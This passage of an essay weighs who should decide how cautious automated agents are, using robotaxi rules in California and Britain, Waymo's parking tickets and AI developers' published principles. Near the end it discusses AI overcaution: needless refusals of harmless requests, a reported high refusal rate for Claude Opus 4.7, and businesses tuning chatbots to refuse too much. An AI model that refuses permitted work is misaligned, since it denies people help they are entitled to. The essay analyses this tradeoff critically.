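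Higher insurance premiums for selfish settings could weaken the prisoner's dilemma. In the three-person example, Johanna's selfish setting kills two people each time it saves her. If her premium reflected that harm, and she valued her own life as much as the insurer values each of theirs, she would pay twice what the setting was worth to her. But few people weigh their own death like any other loss, so a legal limit would probably still be necessary.

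### From crash choices to ordinary driving

Cars rarely face an unavoidable choice between lives, but they decide how much room to leave on every trip. Krügel and Uhl argue that automated cars distribute risk among road users even in ordinary traffic, whether or not anyone intends it. In their representative German survey, people were willing to take some risk to benefit others. That makes the dilemma less severe than the table implies, at least if people would choose the same way when buying a car.

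Following distance only partly fits the prisoner's dilemma. In dense traffic, other drivers pull into a 40-metre gap, so each car gains by closing up, whatever the others do. If all of them close up, nobody gains a place and everyone has less room to stop. But the lane also carries more cars per hour, a benefit that has no counterpart in an example that counts only deaths. Whether everyone is worse off depends on how many crashes the shorter gaps cause.

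Two cars that reach a four-way stop together face a different problem. Each does best by going first, but if the other is already going, waiting is much better than colliding. Whether a car should be assertive therefore depends on what the other does. Giving both cars the same setting doesn't help, since two cautious cars will wait for each other and two assertive ones may crash. They need a rule that treats them differently, such as priority for the car on the right.

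Gogoll and Müller's argument also depends on people changing places. Johanna accepts the mandatory rule because she is as likely to benefit from it as to be killed by it. People who never drive don't change places with a driver who picks one of Tesla's assertive profiles. A common limit would protect them but might leave the driver worse off, so regulators would have to defend it as protection for others rather than as a benefit to everyone.

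In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović rejects both kinds of setting. He argues that a selfish setting treats other people merely as a means to the passenger's survival, and that a mandatory one treats whoever it sacrifices the same way and also takes the decision away from the individual. He would give cars no rule for choosing between lives. That is possible for rare crashes, but a car always needs a following distance, and if nobody chooses one deliberately, it will result from the engineers' other choices.

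### Disagreement, local habits and mistakes

A mandatory setting could lead to more deaths if it deterred people from buying safer cars. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* reports a survey in Britain and Japan in which fewer people said they would buy a driverless car with any particular mandated setting than when no setting was mentioned. Most Japanese respondents wanted cars to put pedestrians first, while British respondents were divided.

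Suppose a group of drivers would cause 1,000 deaths driving themselves and 200 in automated cars, and that allowing selfish settings would add one death to the 200. A mandate banning those settings would prevent that death, but the benefit would be cancelled if one driver in 800 refused to switch because of it. Real buyers may care less about the setting than people answering a survey, but even a small effect on sales could be enough. *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* argues for a hybrid in which the state mandates the default. Since many people never change a default, this could achieve much of what a mandate would while putting off fewer buyers.

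Driving habits differ between places as well. The 2020 study of German and Chinese roads found that Chinese drivers overtook without a clear speed advantage much more often than German drivers did. A car set for one country could be timid or pushy in the other. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) presents the adjustable values in RSS as a way to fit local expectations. This works well for conventions such as how readily drivers let others merge. But local tailgating is a poor reason to accept shorter gaps, because braking distances don't depend on custom.

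Regulators can also set the wrong value or rule. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) argues that a car can be at fault under RSS for departing from its prescribed response even when the departure helped other people. When every car follows the same mistaken rule, they all make the same mistake, and there are no cars with different settings to compare them with. Correcting the rule may also be slow. IEEE approved its first amendment to the 2022 standard in 2025, while Waymo has corrected a whole fleet within weeks.

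A regulator can reduce these problems by fixing a limit instead of an exact setting. RSS already works this way. Its formula gives a minimum gap, and a car may always leave more. Contissa and colleagues' cap on selfishness would also let passengers choose any less selfish setting. But such limits restrain only assertiveness. A car that leaves 65 metres where 40 would do meets the minimum but delays everyone behind it. Preventing overcaution would require a second limit, on how much a car may delay other people.

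## Laws and published rules that say who decides

California now has something close to that second limit. Senate Bill 1246, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, gives driverless-car companies new emergency-response duties, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that local penalties can reach $10,000 when a car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes. That penalty would not apply to a car that delays an ambulance for ten minutes. Still, the law allows fines when a stopped car blocks responders, whereas a company whose driverless car runs a stop sign in California receives a written notice and no fine.

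### Notices of noncompliance

Before July 2026, police in California could not ticket a driverless car for a moving violation, because the ticket had to name a driver. Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 law, lets them issue a notice of noncompliance to the company instead. Under *Vehicle Code section 38752* (Public.Law), the notice records the alleged violation, the time and place, and the licence plate. It creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company may contest it. The law sets no specific financial or criminal punishment, according to *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* (Asperin, 2026).

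The bill's author, Assemblymember Phil Ting, meant the notices mainly as data. Ting's office (2024) explained that with enough of them, the DMV could track safety better and adjust companies' permits. A fine punishes one driver for one act, but a fault in Waymo's software can recur in thousands of cars, so finding the fault matters more than punishing one instance of it. A DMV spokesman told the Miami Herald that the manufacturer is "the entity responsible for correcting the behavior".

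In California, an officer who stops a driverless car leaves a notice of noncompliance where the car's registration papers are kept. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) requires the company to send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer thought the driving was dangerous and marked the notice for priority review. A company that fails to report a notice can lose its permit.

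But the DMV might not learn about a notice. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's rules for driverless services, requires officers to send the department a copy only when they record a violation without stopping the car. After a traffic stop, the DMV depends on the company to report itself. The section on notices doesn't require the DMV to publish them either, so outsiders may not be able to learn how often police have used them since July, or for which violations.

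### What the DMV can do next

After a notice, the DMV investigates and decides what the company must fix. If the company can't fix it, the department may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit, according to a DMV statement that The Washington Times (2026) relayed from another news outlet. The rules let the DMV demand video, the software version and a list of similar incidents. The DMV can make the same demands after a credible report from a member of the public or on a publicly accessible platform, so a resident's video can start an inquiry even if no police officer saw a reason for one.

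The rules also let the DMV reduce a company's fleet, its hours or the roads it may use, or require a trained person in each car. The department must normally give 30 days' notice before suspending or revoking a permit, but it can act at once against an imminent hazard. It found such a hazard in November 2026 when, as the Associated Press reported, it barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The DMV doesn't need a police notice for this kind of order. The company can have a hearing within 21 days of asking for one, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The DMV's director, or an officer the director appoints, conducts the hearing.

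A targeted restriction stops far fewer harmless trips than a suspension does. The rules also let the DMV immediately suspend any car with an open federal recall of its driving system. On 19 November, Waymo filed recalls that apparently covered its whole driverless fleet, and it had no remedy yet for one of them. After that, the DMV could probably have taken every Waymo in California off the road. The freeway order removed the cars only from the roads where they had repeatedly driven into work zones.

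California also makes companies certify that their cars will obey traffic law "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of their occupants or other road users. A car may cross a double yellow line to avoid a fallen cyclist. Crossing it because a passenger has waited a minute behind a delivery truck is harder to justify, unless the company can show that the queue behind the car is dangerous. The exception does not cover obstruction alone, so Waymo's defence that drivers must not obstruct traffic depends on the DMV accepting either that passing is lawful or that waiting is unsafe.

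### Recalls and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The federal government does not approve driving software before a company puts it on the road. NHTSA can seek a recall once it finds a safety defect, so its evidence usually comes from real incidents. This avoids banning harmless behaviour, but it leaves people on the street exposed to faults, such as Waymo's with school buses, until someone notices and corrects them. Recalls also address dangerous driving better than overcaution, because a defect has to create an unreasonable risk to safety, and a car that only delays people doesn't meet that standard.

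Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle must pass a self-driving test before deployment, showing that it can drive itself safely and legally. The Act defines "safely" as driving to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" as driving with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. Parliament therefore openly accepted that the cars will sometimes break the law, and left ministers to decide how often is acceptable.

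Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles for self-driving cars. In it, they must aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads that are safer overall than they would be without the cars. The first aim is stricter than beating the average driver. Suppose nine drivers in ten are careful and crash once per million miles, and the tenth is often drunk or tired and crashes ten times. If they all drive the same distance, the average is 1.9 crashes per million miles. A self-driving car that crashed 1.5 times per million miles would have 21% fewer crashes than the average but 50% more than the careful drivers, so its maker could truthfully advertise it as safer than the average driver even though it didn't meet the first aim.

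Competence could also rule out overcaution. British examiners can fail a learner for undue hesitation, and a driver who sits at a clear junction isn't driving competently. But the Act uses the phrase to set a level of safety, so the principles would need a separate provision on whether needless stopping counts against a car.

The Department for Transport called for evidence on the principles in 2025 and aimed to have the whole Act in force in the second half of 2027. Until ministers settle the principles, "careful and competent" guides the people writing them but isn't a standard anyone can test a car against. Once the Act applies in full, each authorised vehicle will have a named company responsible for how it drives. Regulators will be able to fine that company, order it to fix a fault, or suspend its authorisation. The Act also makes it a crime to withhold certain safety information, which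 gives a company a stronger reason to report its own mistakes than the risk of losing a permit alone.

### Fines as a price

A company can treat a fine as a penalty to avoid or as a price to pay. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied Israeli day-care centres that introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late pick-ups roughly doubled, apparently because parents felt they were buying extra time, and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

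Parking tickets are the closest test for driverless cars. City data that Gazetteer SF obtained for *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) show that Waymo received 4,178 tickets in San Francisco in 2025 and 4,131 more by 19 July 2026, 8,309 in total. The fines came to $957,008 by 17 July, an average of about $115. Waymo received 589 tickets in 2024.

The fines don't appear to have reduced the rate of tickets. Waymo received about 80 tickets a week in 2025 and 145 a week in 2026, an increase of about 80%. Its Bay Area fleet grew by about half in roughly the same period, from more than 800 cars to more than 1,200, so tickets per car seem to have risen. This comparison is rough because many of those cars work outside the city, each car may now carry more passengers, and the city may have ticketed more actively.

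At the 2026 rate, the fines come to about $14 per car per week. By July 2026, Waymo was providing more than 500,000 rides a week nationally, and *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026) puts its fleet at nearly 4,000 cars. That is about 125 rides per car per week, so the fines come to about 11 cents per ride.

Whether a fine changes behaviour depends on how often a violation brings one. Suppose the city tickets one illegal stop in 50. The expected fine is $115 / 50 = $2.30 per stop. If Waymo estimates that dropping a passenger at the door instead of round the corner is worth $3 in goodwill, it will keep stopping illegally. Raising the fine to $200 would increase the expected fine to $4 and make the corner the better choice, as would keeping the $115 fine and ticketing one stop in 30. But if the stop delays a bus carrying 40 people by half a minute, they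 lose a total of 20 minutes, worth $6.67 at $20 an hour. That is more than the $4 expected fine, so even a $200 fine would be too low to make the company take their time fully into account.

Stopping in transit zones is the most common violation, with 2,038 of the tickets. It can also prevent wheelchair users from boarding, because the bus can't reach the kerb. Cities can charge more for the stops that cause the most harm. Waymo's 83 tickets in Austin averaged about $112, but one for parking in a space for disabled drivers cost $519, according to Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit*.

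Waymo told The Washington Times (2025) that its cars typically stop in a restricted zone only if the alternative is a busy road or a place far from the passenger's destination. Herger goes further and blames the city, arguing that legal kerb space is so scarce that a taxi can hardly avoid stopping illegally. If so, fines can do little to change where the cars stop.

The tickets are too concentrated for that to be the whole explanation. In the city data that Herger cites, 577 of them were issued at one address, 85 North Point Street near Fisherman's Wharf. At the average fine, those tickets cost Waymo about $66,000, slightly more than all its San Francisco tickets in 2024. Two other locations account for another 657 tickets, bringing the three locations' share to 15% of the total. Waymo could have kept its cars away from those kerbs by changing a map. The city could instead mark a legal loading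 bay nearby, which would shorten passengers' walks and keep bus stops clear.

The threat of losing a permit affects companies much more than parking fines do. After California's freeway order, Waymo took its driverless cars off freeways in its other markets too. But the threat gives companies little guidance on smaller choices, because while a company can calculate what a $115 ticket costs, it can't easily predict how many notices for rolling through stop signs the DMV will tolerate. If it expects the DMV to tolerate a few, the fines for blocking responders and the lack of fines for moving violations will both push it towards more assertive driving.

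### The rules that AI developers publish

No comparable permit governs how readily a chatbot answers or a coding agent acts. The most detailed rules come from developers. Anthropic publishes a constitution that describes how it wants its Claude models to behave and why. The January 2026 version states that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe and has real downsides, though these are sometimes worth accepting.

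It also asks Claude to imagine a thousand different people sending the same message. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, could use the answer to harm others. It should grant other requests even if most senders mean harm, because the possible harm is small or the benefit large. These are thresholds like the one in the truck example. Refusing at one in a thousand implies that a harmful answer is at least 999 times as bad as a needless refusal, while answering when most senders are malicious implies that it is less bad than a refusal.

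Anthropic recognises that waiting for a person during a long task wastes time. It wants Claude to look for ways to ask a question while continuing to work, or to make its choices easy to undo. But Anthropic considers a pause for confirmation most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive step.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI tells its models to assume good intentions and not to avoid a subject merely because it is sensitive. It asks agents to stay within a scope agreed with the user, which covers the subgoals they may pursue and the side effects they may cause, such as spending money or deleting data. This resembles the statement of scope that reduced both kinds of error in coding agents' permission checks.

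Both companies rank the people who can change these settings.

| Who | Under Anthropic's constitution | Under OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Sets limits that nobody else can lift, such as a ban on serious help with mass-casualty weapons | Sets top-level rules that nobody else can override |
| Business deploying it | May loosen or tighten many defaults, and widen or narrow what its users can change | May change defaults within OpenAI's rules |
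| User | May change some defaults, such as asking for blunt criticism, unless the business forbids it | May change defaults that OpenAI and the business have left open |

Anthropic tells Claude to scrutinise requests to loosen its behaviour more than requests to be more careful. That is sensible when the person asking might be lying, but it means caution accumulates easily. If a developer, a business and a separate filter each wrongly and independently block 2% of harmless requests, together they block 1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9% of them. Anthropic reduces the harm a little by having Claude tell users what it can't help with, whatever the business has instructed, so that they can look for help elsewhere.

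With a published principle, unlike a law, the company writes the rule, can change it and judges whether its own product complies. Publication does let outsiders compare the aim with the result. Anthropic has stated a concern about needless refusal, yet Claude Opus 4.7 had a high refusal rate on RefusalBench's benign tasks, though a separate filter may have caused some of those refusals. A scientist can point out the mismatch, but Anthropic's constitution gives the scientist no right to an answer.

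### Asking the public

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried drafting such principles with the public in 2023. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to reflect the country's mix of ages, incomes and regions, submitted 1,127 proposed rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on each other's proposals. The organisers kept proposals that found support across groups with different opinions and turned them into a constitution, which overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

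Anthropic then trained one small model on each version. The two models scored about equally on language and mathematics tests, and people who talked to them found them similarly helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test. Public input therefore didn't make the model noticeably worse, at least at that scale, but the experiment didn't focus on refusals and provides little evidence about them.

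OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to contested requests, and published the results in August 2025. It compared their rankings with the ones its Model Spec implied, found broad agreement, and revised the Spec in some of the places where they differed. Ranking answers is a better way to learn where people want the balance between caution and assertiveness than voting on principles, because almost everyone will agree that a chatbot should be both helpful and safe.

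Neither exercise quantified the tradeoff between harmful answers and needless refusals. Anthropic could ask a panel whether one fewer harmful answer about chemical weapons is worth 98 needless refusals, the approximate ratio in the Claude Opus 4.5 example. The company already answers this question whenever it releases a model, though people might find the question strange. In both exercises, the company also decided what to ask and which results to adopt.

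### Who should decide?

The candidates differ in what they know and what they can do about it.

| Who decides | Sees best | Can change | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Errors across all its cars or models | The software, and so the trade-off itself | Customers, courts and regulators |
| Deploying business | Its own customers and tasks | Defaults the developer leaves open | Its customers and its contract |
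| User | The purpose of this trip or task | A profile, a mode or the request | The law, if others are harmed |
| Affected public | Danger and obstruction where they live | Very little directly | – |
| Regulator | What companies and police report | Permits, limits and recalls | Legislators and courts |

On knowledge alone, developers have the strongest claim to decide how cautious an agent should be. Only Waymo can compare millions of its cars' trips, correct the whole fleet within weeks and improve the cars' ability to tell danger from safety. But it earns money from every completed ride, while cyclists bear part of the risk. In *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), an application to expand its service, Waymo reserves the right to change its cars' operating parameters at various times within the conditions the state has approved, so the company chooses how the cars drive inside those limits.

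A deploying business knows its setting better than the developer does. A hospital may need exact drug doses that a homework helper for children should withhold, and a health company may not want coding agents to send messages unasked. But the business may choose whatever protects it from complaints. If a harmful answer would bring a lawsuit and a needless refusal would have little consequence, the business will make its agent refuse too much. With robotaxis, the deploying business is often not a separate check on the developer, because they are the same company. Waymo, for example, builds the driving system and also runs the taxi service.

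The case for letting users decide depends on who bears the harm and whether users understand what a setting will do. A programmer working alone on a hobby project can reasonably switch off every permission prompt, because only their own files are at risk if the agent goes too far. Someone who picks the Mad Max setting in a Tesla also exposes pedestrians to some of the risk.

People on the street bear that risk without getting the ride, which is a good reason to give them a say. In California they can object but have little control over the rules. San Francisco asked the state to reconsider its 2023 decision to let Waymo charge for driverless rides. The city objected that the approval set no limits on area, hours or fleet size and did not require Waymo to report when its cars obstructed streets. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks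 and blocked it for hours. KQED (2026) reports that the mayor responded by writing to the state's transport secretary to ask for tougher rules.

Anyone may also protest a company's expansion to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services. San Diego's public transit operator protested Waymo's expansion. The commission received that protest and 29 supportive responses (CPUC, 2026), and it approved the expansion in August 2026. Emergency officials, by contrast, can declare an area off limits, and a company must then direct its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes.

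The objection to a local veto is that residents experience the danger and obstruction near their homes but not the loss of other people's trips. If each city had a veto, a driverless car might also have to change its behaviour at every city boundary. A representative panel of riders and non-riders would make better decisions than whoever complains most, provided it saw how often the cars were too cautious and how often they were too assertive.

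A regulator can bind every company at once and consider harm to people who will never be customers. Courts and legislators can overrule it. Its main handicap is that it learns most of what it knows from the companies it regulates. Its officials may also be too cautious, because they expect blame for a death they allowed but seldom for journeys that never happened. California's experience shows that they can face the opposite pressure once stalled cars block fire engines. The version of SB 1246 that the Assembly Transportation Committee analysed before it passed would also make state agencies publish monthly statistics on companies' remote and on-site support staff. Those figures would help outsiders judge whether a company has enough staff to respond when its cars stop and need help.
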